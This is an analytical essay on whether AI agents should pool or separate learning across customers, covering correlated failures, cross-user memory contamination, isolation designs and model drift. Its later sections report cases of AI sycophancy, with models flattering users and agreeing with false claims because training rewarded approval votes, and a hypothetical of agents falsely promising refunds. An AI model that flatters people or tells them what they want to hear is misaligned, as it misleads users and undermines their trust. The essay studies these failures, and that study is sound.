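Insurance normally works because the total of many independent losses is predictable. With 100,000 customers whose failures are independent, an insurer would expect 1,000 claims a day and would typically be off by about 31, or 3%. If all these customers share one update, losses on the worst day grow in proportion to the number of customers. The insurer would then have to hold enough capital for 100,000 simultaneous claims, limit what it pays, or exclude shared failures from the policy. It could also insure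 customers of different providers, which would make the largest likely loss smaller, but losses of that smaller size would occur more often.

None of this matters to someone who cares only about the expected number of failures, which is 10 in every case. The argument requires harm to grow faster than the number of simultaneous failures. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which it does. Three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent job candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two, those candidates get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, every candidate gets at least one offer.

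Coinciding failures can also be less harmful than scattered ones. A thousand simultaneous complaints are hard to overlook, and engineers may need to diagnose the cause only once. Whether coinciding failures are less harmful depends on whether the harm continues until the fault is repaired. A coding agent that stops working for an hour is mostly an inconvenience, but a malfunctioning refund agent can pay out a lot of money in that time.

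### Why firms may choose the same algorithm anyway

In the illustrations, sharing causes harm through a fault. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, the same for both firms but unknown to them. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than a human but gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two human evaluators make independent errors. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

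A small example using one of the ranking models they study shows the firms' incentives. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies the ranking's probability by 0.5 for a human and 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm therefore puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a human. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

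| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm whose rival uses a human does better with the algorithm, because it is more accurate. The decision is closer when the rival uses the algorithm. In that case, a firm that chooses first gets 1.472 on average with the algorithm and 1.429 with a human. A firm that chooses second gets 1.000 with the algorithm, since it has to take the second name on a list its rival has already used. It would get 1.029 with a human, who might recognise a good candidate the algorithm underrated. Each firm is equally likely to go first or second, so the algorithm is still the better choice on average, because the 0.043 gain from going first is larger than the 0.029 loss from going second.

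Each firm therefore prefers the algorithm whatever the other does. When both choose it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both used humans.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen for any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. The first concerns two independent, equally accurate rankings that disagree about the best candidate: the top choice of either ranking must still be better on average than its second choice. The other condition is that a firm choosing second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The proof has three steps:

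1. Choose the algorithm's accuracy so that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and a human. At this point, the combined value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm equals the value of going first with a human plus the value of going second with a human after a rival who used the algorithm.
2. Compare this with both firms using humans. The value of going first with a human is the same, but the second firm now follows a less accurate rival and does better. The total is therefore higher when both use humans.
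3. Make the algorithm slightly more accurate. Each firm now strictly prefers it, but if the increase is small enough, the total is still lower than with two humans.

The result is only that sharing hurts at some level of accuracy. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, both firms gain from using it. The losses can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one example with two firms, and in an example with three firms each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect beyond the accuracy of the ranking. With 15 candidates and another type of error, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

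Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the damage in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. The best possible total is at most twice the total the firms reach when each follows its own interest, for any number of firms and algorithms. The proof assumes that every ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. (The first author is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.)

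Without that assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. In the paper's example, a shared algorithm always ranks one very valuable candidate first and worthless candidates below. Every firm uses it because it might get to choose first, and all but one hire someone worthless. Limited bias weakens the guarantee gradually. If a ranking can be up to twice as likely to put two candidates in the wrong order as in the right one, the bound rises from 2 to 5. The guarantee therefore covers random errors better than systematic ones, and drift in a shared model is likely to produce systematic errors.

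### Sharing only some components

Customers' agents are rarely identical. Even if they share a base model or training records, their instructions, data and tools may differ. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea of monoculture to such cases. Its *component-sharing hypothesis* is that systems built from the same components will tend to fail the same people. The paper focuses on the people whom the systems judge, while Kleinberg and Raghavan measure losses to the firms.

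One measure separates joint failure from general inaccuracy by dividing the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. In the bad-update example, two given customers both fail on about 0.108% of days, compared with 0.01% under independence, so the ratio is about 11.

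Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of shared training data. They trained models for several prediction tasks, such as whether a person was employed or had health insurance. In one version all the models learned from the same records, while in the other each learned from different records from the same source. The two versions had nearly identical error rates, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the difference between the two versions shrank as the datasets grew.

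The results for shared base models were mixed. On photographs of faces, models that started from the same base model failed together less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the base model's much broader training kept the later models from learning the quirks of one dataset. In both the image and the language experiments, models failed together more often when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged base model than when they retrained all the weights.

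However, the number of weights that models shared was a poor predictor of how often they failed together. One method left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged, and its models failed together about as often as fully retrained ones. Local adaptation may therefore reduce coinciding failures even when agents share most of their weights. The experiments used small classifiers rather than agents, so they support the general idea more than any particular estimate for agents.

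*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes one way shared data can cause joint failure. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population, the chance that a dataset of n records contains nobody from the group is (1 − p)^n. For a group of one in a thousand and a dataset of 1,000 records, this is about 37%. When the group is missing, all models trained on the dataset may fail the same people, because nothing in the data distinguishes the group. Retraining with different random settings doesn't reliably help, because the data still lacks that information.

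The same calculation also supports pooling. Suppose five firms have 1,000 records each. If each firm trains on its own records, each has a 37% chance of missing the group, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.7%. If they pool their records, the chance that the group is missing from all 5,000 is also 0.7%, but otherwise every firm's model has at least one example to learn from. Pooling is better here, provided that the model can still learn from a handful of unusual records in the larger dataset. Firms are more likely to all miss a group when they share one limited dataset than when they combine separate ones.

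### Where the comparison with monoculture fails

The algorithm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model never changes. It doesn't learn from the firms that use it, so one firm's practices cannot reach another, and no update can introduce a new fault. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover how often a global model drifts, how quickly an error spreads, or how the global model's answers can shape the feedback it learns from next.

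The firms' loss also comes from competition, because when they share a ranking, the firm that chooses second finds the best candidate already hired. Two shops that handle refunds with the same agent don't compete this way, since a correct refund at one takes nothing from the other. If the agent becomes more accurate, both can benefit in full. The theorem is more relevant to customers whose agents pursue the same scarce things, such as job candidates, advertising space or a supplier's last stock.

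The comparison works better as an account of incentives. A customer who chooses a pooled agent benefits from its accuracy but bears only part of the harm when everyone fails at once. Some of that harm falls on other customers, who wait longer for support, and on insurers whose policies don't distinguish between shared and separate failures. Each customer can therefore have good reason to join the same pool even if customers as a group would prefer less sharing. This doesn't require competition for the same candidates, but it does require simultaneous failures to do more harm than scattered ones.

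## The case for keeping customers' learning separate

Pooling works best for lessons that hold everywhere, such as checking that a file exists before reading it. But much of what an agent learns from a customer is true only for that customer. Refund policies, reporting formats and the meaning of "last year" differ between organisations, often for good reasons, and an agent that applies one organisation's rules to another will make mistakes. People who favour separation conclude that an agent should use such lessons only for the customer it learned them from.

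The case for separation amounts to a claim that customers differ a great deal in much of what agents learn from them. In partial pooling, this means that t², the variance between customers, is large, which raises the weight given to a customer's own data, w = n/(n + s²/t²). In the refund example, w was only 1/6 for a shop with two refunds. If the variance between shops were 100 instead of 1, w would be 0.95, and the agent should rely almost entirely on the shop's own two refunds. The weight is also close to 1 when a customer states a rule outright, because there is hardly any scatter and s² is close to zero.

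### Testing whether one user's habits harm another

The main evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who described shared memory in terms of write, read and act operations. To measure the harm, they ran each later request twice:

without the earlier interaction: (y⁻, a⁻) = f(v, x′, R(S, v, x′))

with the earlier interaction: (y⁺, a⁺) = f(v, x′, R(S′, v, x′))

The two runs differ only in whether the store includes what the earlier user's interaction left behind (S′) or not (S). A run counts as contaminated if that leftover content makes the later user's result worse.

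They tested two agents, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital databases, and its memory holds past questions together with the code that answered them. Yang and colleagues tried it on two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other agent, from a framework called MURMUR, helps people in a simulated Slack workspace, and everyone's past conversations stay in its context. The researchers distinguish three kinds of contamination:

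- *Semantic* contamination changes what the agent takes a request to mean. One Slack user explains that the #general channel is only for official announcements. A later user asks for a survey in the channel with the most members, and the agent posts it in #random, where half as many people see it.
- *Transformation* contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wants hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who asks for a count gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
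- *Procedural* contamination changes the steps the agent follows. One user wants each patient counted once in a ranking of common procedures, and the agent then counts this way for someone who wanted every procedure included.

The earlier interaction caused the agent to fail in 59.6% of the later runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack, although it had completed all the tasks correctly without that interaction. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, which a user could easily mistake for right ones. On MIMIC-III, the agent returned no answer in 41% of the failures, so the user would have known something was wrong.

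These rates are closer to the chance of harm once an agent retrieves a misleading record than to how often contamination happens in practice. The researchers wrote the 34 conventions by hand so that each would cause an error if the agent reused it, and they chose later tasks related to the convention. EHRAgent's memory also held only five records, and it retrieved four for each request, so the misleading one was almost certain to be among them. If one request in a hundred retrieved such a record, a rate of 60% would mean harm to 0.6% of requests.

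The experiments also concern colleagues who share an agent, not separate companies. Companies probably differ more in their conventions than colleagues do, so using another company's record would do more harm than using a colleague's. But companies' databases and requests are also less alike, so the agent might retrieve another company's records less often. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

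The problem doesn't seem to be limited to GPT-4o. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that all 20 models tested, from nine families, were susceptible to contamination from earlier content, at rates from 20% to 100%. Models tended to correct a false fact that contradicted their own knowledge, but planted preferences and instructions persisted through all ten turns of the test. A borrowed refund rule is more like a preference, since nothing in a model's general knowledge contradicts it.

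Labelling the records helps only partly. In one test, Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, each labelled with its owner, and told the agents that these were only hints. Among failed tasks in which an agent had seen such preferences, they confirmed that it had wrongly applied one in 3.5% of delivery, shopping and travel tasks and 3.4% of coding tasks. For one model, Gemma 4, the rate on coding tasks was 10.7%. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Yang and colleagues, who chose tasks on which a borrowed convention would mislead the agent, but they show that newer models sometimes ignore a clear label.

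### Cleaning records before storage

Yang and colleagues tested a method, *Sanitized Shared Interaction*, that keeps the useful part of each record instead of ending all transfer between users. Before the system saves an interaction, a language model rewrites it, keeping the basic task and removing personal preferences, formatting requests and local definitions. If the model can't separate the two safely, the system saves nothing. The table shows contamination rates before and after this cleaning.

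| Kind of contamination | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning works well on Slack because the shared store contains only conversation, so deleting the sentence that states a convention removes the convention. In the hospital databases, the convention also survives in the stored code. One user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. EHRAgent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning step removed the request for the size of the change but left the code, and a later user who asked the same question without that request got 26 instead of −1. The code was arguably wrong for the first user too, because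 the range of all readings isn't the size of the change between the first and the last. A shared store can therefore preserve ordinary mistakes as well as local conventions.

The residue is largest on MIMIC-III, whose database has 17 tables. More than half of the queries combine at least three of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent copies stored code more often because such queries are hard to write from scratch. A program could in principle find and remove a rounding rule, which sits in one function call, but a counting procedure can shape the whole query, so deleting a single line would not remove it.

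They suggest recording which user and task each record came from, rechecking a record before another user's agent relies on it, and writing new code from the cleaned description instead of reusing the old code. Their experiments measure only contamination, not how useful the cleaned records still are to later users.

### A separate memory for each customer

A provider can avoid the cleaning problem by never mixing the records. If each customer v has its own store S_v, the read operation becomes

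z = R(S_v, v, x′)

Another customer's interactions never enter S_v, so they can't affect z, whatever the language model does.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, recommends a version of this design. Its *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises developers to divide an agent's memory by session, user, customer, agent or group, depending on the task. An agent should be able to access another division only if the developer has explicitly allowed it. In the AWS memory service, each record has a path that includes the user's identifier. A separate permission system limits which paths an agent may open, and it blocks the request if the agent constructs the wrong path.

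Salesforce uses a similar method on a platform where its teams build agents. Saraf explains in *Creating a Multi-Tenant AI Agent Platform Handling 7K+ Sessions Without Cross-Team Interference* that the platform stores each conversation under a key containing the customer's and session's identifiers. It also deletes conversation data after 24 hours. This keeps customers apart, but the session store can't hold lessons for more than a day, so any longer-term learning has to happen elsewhere.

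These designs put the boundary in ordinary software because language models enforce it poorly. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested agents that serve several users of one organisation and found that even leading models don't reliably withhold information from people who shouldn't have it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which software checks did better. Dividing the store, filtering records by owner and checking ownership before returning a record each blocked the leak traced to pooled retrieval.

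Software that controls access to records can still miss a case. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that serves many customers. They required that an agent receive only records it was entitled to see, however it requested them. In their tests, the service kept different customers' records separate. But an agent that requested a record by its identifier could read one reserved for other agents of the same customer, because the service checked only which customer the agent belonged to when handling such requests. The operator fixed the fault during the study.

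How finely a provider divides the memory matters as much as how well it enforces the division. Separating hospitals from one another would not have prevented the "last year" error if both users worked at the same hospital. Dividing the memory by user would prevent it, but each colleague would then have to teach their own agent the same things. AWS accepts shared areas, such as a product manual that every support agent reads, as long as someone has designed and authorised them. It also recommends signing sensitive records to reveal tampering, but a signature doesn't help with the refund rule, which is a genuine record in the wrong place.

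### Separate weights on a common base model

A provider can also train separately for each customer without storing a whole model for each. The usual method is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights W unchanged and adds a small correction for customer u:

customer's weights = W + ΔW_u, where ΔW_u = s × B_u × A_u

B_u is a tall, narrow matrix, A_u is a short, wide one, and s is a scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B_u has eight columns, the two small matrices together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. The pair is called an *adapter*. *WASP* (2026) uses one adapter per user and keeps updating it as new conversations arrive. Training on the first shop's tickets would change only that shop's adapter, and deleting the adapter would remove what the training had added.

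Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, examined how much of such an adapter is personal. The private adapters in their comparison had 4.19 million parameters and took up about 8.4 megabytes each, so 1,024 of them would take up 8.6 gigabytes. That is a modest amount of storage per user for a business customer, but it adds up to a lot for a service with millions of individual users.

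They then looked for patterns in the adapters of one group of users and tested whether other users' adapters shared them. Thirty-two directions found in the first group, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the other users' weight changes, measured by squared size. The same number of random directions accounted for 0.8%. More than half of what the training stored as private was therefore common to many users. The remainder may still matter, since a refund rule may need only a small change to the weights.

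The LINEUP system learns a bank of reusable corrections from one set of users, then freezes it and shares it with new users. For each new user, it selects and combines corrections based on that user's history and trains only eight user-specific numbers. At 1,024 users, it needs about 151 megabytes in total. New users' data can't reach anyone else while the bank stays frozen, but an error already in the bank could affect every new user.

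*Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) warns that continuously updating the shared part with varied data can mix users' information together and make it harder to isolate customers. It proposes training the shared part on public data and giving each customer a very small correction on top. This keeps customers' private rules out of the shared part, but it also keeps out anything useful that only customers know.

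### A shared layer with an entry check

A provider can compromise by keeping customers' records separate by default and sharing only reviewed lessons. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, proposes for such a review the principle that writing a record to a shared store may keep or narrow the range of cases it applies to, but must never silently widen it. The refund record violates this principle because the agent dropped the condition "at this shop" when saving it.

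Bassill describes one form of review in a post about EmilyAI, a service that monitors companies' networks for attacks. A pattern enters the shared layer only after it has appeared at a minimum number of customers who agreed to take part, and after a waiting period. The service removes identifying details first and logs each transfer. A company that runs the product on its own premises still gets an agent that learns from its feedback, but it doesn't get what the service learns from other customers. The post is a vendor's account of its own design and reports no results. The minimum exists mainly to protect privacy, and it delays warnings about new attacks, which are most valuable before several customers have been hit.

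Requiring a minimum number of customers to use a rule before it is shared would keep out many local rules, but this filter weakens as the provider grows. Suppose 1% of shops refund every return at once, and a rule needs five shops to be shared. A provider with 100 shops would expect one such shop, so the rule would probably stay local. A provider with 1,000 shops would expect ten, so the rule would probably be shared even though it is wrong for the other 990. Requiring a percentage of customers instead would fix this, but a rule that suits 60% of shops could still pass and be wrong for the rest. The reviewer therefore also has to record where each rule applies.

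Reviewing records can improve the shared layer as well as protect it. Hu and colleagues compared their own two-step method, in which only accepted edits to users' private records reach the shared layer, with a direct method. The direct method sends raw sessions straight to the model that manages the shared layer. On three sets of coding tasks, the two-step method produced 40, 17 and 1 shared entries, while the direct method produced 67, 79 and 82. The agents' average score was 69.3 with the two-step method and 65.6 with the direct one, although nearly all of the gain came from two of the three sets.

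### What the laboratories' terms keep separate

Some of the largest model developers already separate customers by contract, though mainly for business customers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, explains that the company trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from the programming interface (API) on which other companies build agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar distinction.

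| Developer | Consumer accounts | Business accounts and API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on conversations unless the user opts out | Doesn't train on content unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it (terms as of October 2025) | Doesn't train on content unless the customer opts in or sends feedback |

The exceptions matter to a business that wants to contribute nothing. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a business user who clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may make the chat available for training, so an employee could contribute a conversation by accident. For consumers, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* lets the company use conversations flagged in a safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. Opting out doesn't necessarily undo earlier training. In *What if I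 want to keep my history on but disable model*, OpenAI promises only to keep new conversations out of training.

These terms control whose data is used to train a model, but a business that contributes no data can still receive a model shaped by other people's feedback. Suppose the second shop builds its support agent on a laboratory's API and shares no tickets. The agent will still be affected by any consumer conversations the laboratory used to train that model. If those consumers preferred confident reassurance, the agent may be more likely to tell a buyer that the money is on its way. The shop's complaints about such promises never enter the training data.

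The shop could change this by sharing data. OpenAI invites API customers to contribute feedback, test results and training examples, partly because they have few ways to make its models evolve with their needs. Customers can opt out later. But sharing its tickets would give up some of the separation the shop wanted, while keeping them private means the next model will reflect other people's preferences.

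### What separation costs and what it leaves in common

Defenders of pooling reply that separation hurts small customers most, because newcomers gain the most from a shared prior. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in agents that navigate websites. They kept the training examples and test tasks fixed and changed only how they divided them among 20 simulated users. The table shows how many percentage points sharing added to the proportion of steps the agent got right.

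| Test tasks for which the user already had examples from the same website | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 |
| 50% | 1.30 |
| 99% | −0.13 |

The gain also depends on the quality of the shared examples, which came from human demonstrations. When the researchers replaced all of them with records of agents' own attempts, including failed ones, the gain for users with no examples of their own fell from 4.7 points to 0.3 in a comparable test. A commercial provider's pool would be mostly agents' attempts, so it would need good filtering for newcomers to benefit as much as they did from the human demonstrations. But strict filtering leaves fewer examples to share.

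Sui and colleagues also found, on one classification task, that separate weights improved accuracy less than learning across users did. A model without personalisation was right 78.3% of the time. With a single past record from the user, a private adapter raised this to 79.3%, while LINEUP, which draws on patterns from other users, raised it to 80.6%. The private adapter was added to a model that had already learned the task from other people's data, so a fully separate design would probably have done worse.

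The other reply is that separation prevents one customer's data from misleading another customer's agent, but doesn't make what the agents learn independent. They still share a base model, along with any errors it passes on, and they may also share a method of learning. Suppose a provider trains a private adapter for each of 1,000 shops and rewards every adapter when buyers seem satisfied. Buyers everywhere like to hear that their money is coming, so many of the adapters could learn to promise it. The same flawed reward would then cause failures at many shops at once, even though the provider had pooled no data.

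A new base model can also disrupt all the private adapters at once. Training fits each correction ΔW_u to particular weights W, so if the provider replaces W, the old corrections may no longer work, and the provider has to retrain or at least retest every one. Private memories survive the change more easily because they are text, but the new model may interpret them differently. Customers with separate learning therefore still need a staged release whenever the provider changes the base model.

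## Can a shared model drift without anyone noticing?

A provider can correct a drifting model only after someone notices the drift. The most detailed public evidence on how long that takes comes from two episodes at OpenAI, which has published its own account of each. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter people and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI's release tests did not detect the problem. Between November 2025 and April 2026, models in the GPT-5 series mentioned goblins more and more often, and the company needed about four months to find the cause.

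Published cases can show how drift gets past a developer's checks, but not how often, because drift that nobody notices isn't reported.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model is *sycophantic* when it flatters users or agrees with them where it should disagree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how GPT-4o became more sycophantic despite several rounds of testing. To update ChatGPT, OpenAI often tests many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them in one model. The training uses several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and user approval, and the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

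The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. These votes are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

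A simplified example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless alone can have this effect together. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and correcting it scores 1 point higher than agreeing on the primary signal but 2 points lower on the votes. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the votes have 20%, the correction leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. Moving another 10% of the total weight to the votes cuts this lead to 0.1, so training still favours the correction. After two such changes, agreement leads by 0.2 and training favours it instead. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen the correction lead both times.

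OpenAI's explanation fits this pattern, but the company called it an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the votes from that of the other changes.

The checks before release gave conflicting results. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update.

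The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure votes, preferences between two answers and how people use the product. The update had trained the model partly to earn better votes, so better votes in the test could mean that the answers had improved or that they had become more pleasing. If a developer trains and tests on the same signal, any drift that raises that signal will look like an improvement.

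Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned the company. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Decoder reports that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It says management approved the release anyway because users in the A/B test had returned more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* credits a similar account to The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In both versions, OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to the doubts of people who had used the model.

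After the release, events moved quickly.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model's behaviour was wrong and, late that night, changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | Began returning all users to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | Completed the rollback, which took about 24 hours |

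OpenAI recognised the problem three days after it began releasing the update and removed the update two days later, so most of the delay came before the diagnosis. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

But the drift may have started earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of" updates in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that he and other executives had already received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had problems with sycophancy. If these reports are right, the public outcry came only after the last and largest step of a longer drift,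 and the rollback undid only that step.

In this case, feedback from many users contributed to a global model's drift. The size of the drift is unclear because neither of OpenAI's reports gives the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update. No one measured whether agents built on GPT-4o became worse at their tasks.

### Whether users' votes reward agreement

Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy is a concern across the industry and has no easy fix. But people don't prefer agreement in every setting. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgments between answers:

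- Chatbot Arena, in which visitors to a public website compare two models' answers
- HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers choose the more helpful of two answers
- Community Alignment, in which people from five countries choose among four answers

An automated grader rated how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. It matched human labels on about 92% and 93% of examples in two checks. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

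| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 8.6 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.2 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | 19.6 | 14.7 | 3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 23.4 | 3.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Some of the preference is justified, since a model should agree with valid claims. This suggests that human feedback doesn't always teach flattery. But Chatbot Arena visitors, who probably resemble people voting in ChatGPT more closely than paid annotators do, favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, where it does the most harm.

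Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model can learn the wrong lesson from sound judgments. If most claims in the data are valid, people will rightly prefer answers that agree with them, but training may teach the model that agreement in general is rewarded.

A modest preference can then have a larger effect, depending on how strongly the developer trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let p be the probability that a model agrees with a particular false claim before training. In an idealised form of this training, the probability of each answer is multiplied by a weight that rises with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If m₁ is the average weight of the answers that agree and m₀ the average weight of those that don't,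 then

change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

The model becomes more sycophantic whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. A model that almost never agrees with the claim barely changes, because the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero. If m₁ is 1.5 times m₀, a model that agreed half the time will now agree 60% of the time, and one that agreed once in 1,000 answers will agree 1.5 times in 1,000. A test with a few thousand questions would probably miss the second change. Shapira and colleagues often found that the reward favoured agreement, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested.

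### Creature words from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The drift in the GPT-5 models was slower, and it came from a reward that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI then looked into the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%, but this didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

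OpenAI's staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", Gizmodo reports. This time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated in answers to people who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

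OpenAI then compared outputs that contained creature words with outputs from the same training tasks that didn't. The reward signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, not creature words, but it tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. During training, however, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can spread such a habit:

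1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model then uses the word even more readily.

This loop helps explain why GPT-5.5 inherited the habit. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction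 there to suppress the habit.

It is less clear how far the habit had spread to other users before GPT-5.5. The blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" fell 3.2% under the default personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while they rose about fortyfold under Nerdy. If so, the increase that people noticed with GPT-5.4 came almost entirely from Nerdy's small share of responses. The evidence that the habit spread beyond Nerdy comes mainly from OpenAI's measurements during training and from GPT-5.5 itself.

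The creature words did little harm, and users' votes didn't cause them, but they show that training meant for one setting can affect others. In a pooled agent, that setting could be one customer's instructions. A provider might reward promising a same-day refund only in conversations where the shop's instructions allow it, and the model could still become more likely to promise one elsewhere. Few ChatGPT users would have thought to forbid mentions of goblins, but a shop with clear refund instructions of its own would have some protection.

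Mentions of goblins are also easy to count once someone thinks to do it, whereas no single word reveals a growing tendency to reassure buyers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced this less visible kind of drift in a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They chose values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. The judge then scored the model's answers under instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common in the models trained with the emphasised values. The effect is modest, and values picked at random pushed the model in either direction.

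### An illustration of how drift can compound

A single update may change a model too little for anyone to notice, but later updates can add to the change. The following model, with invented numbers, shows when this becomes a serious problem:

drift after an update = g × drift before it + b

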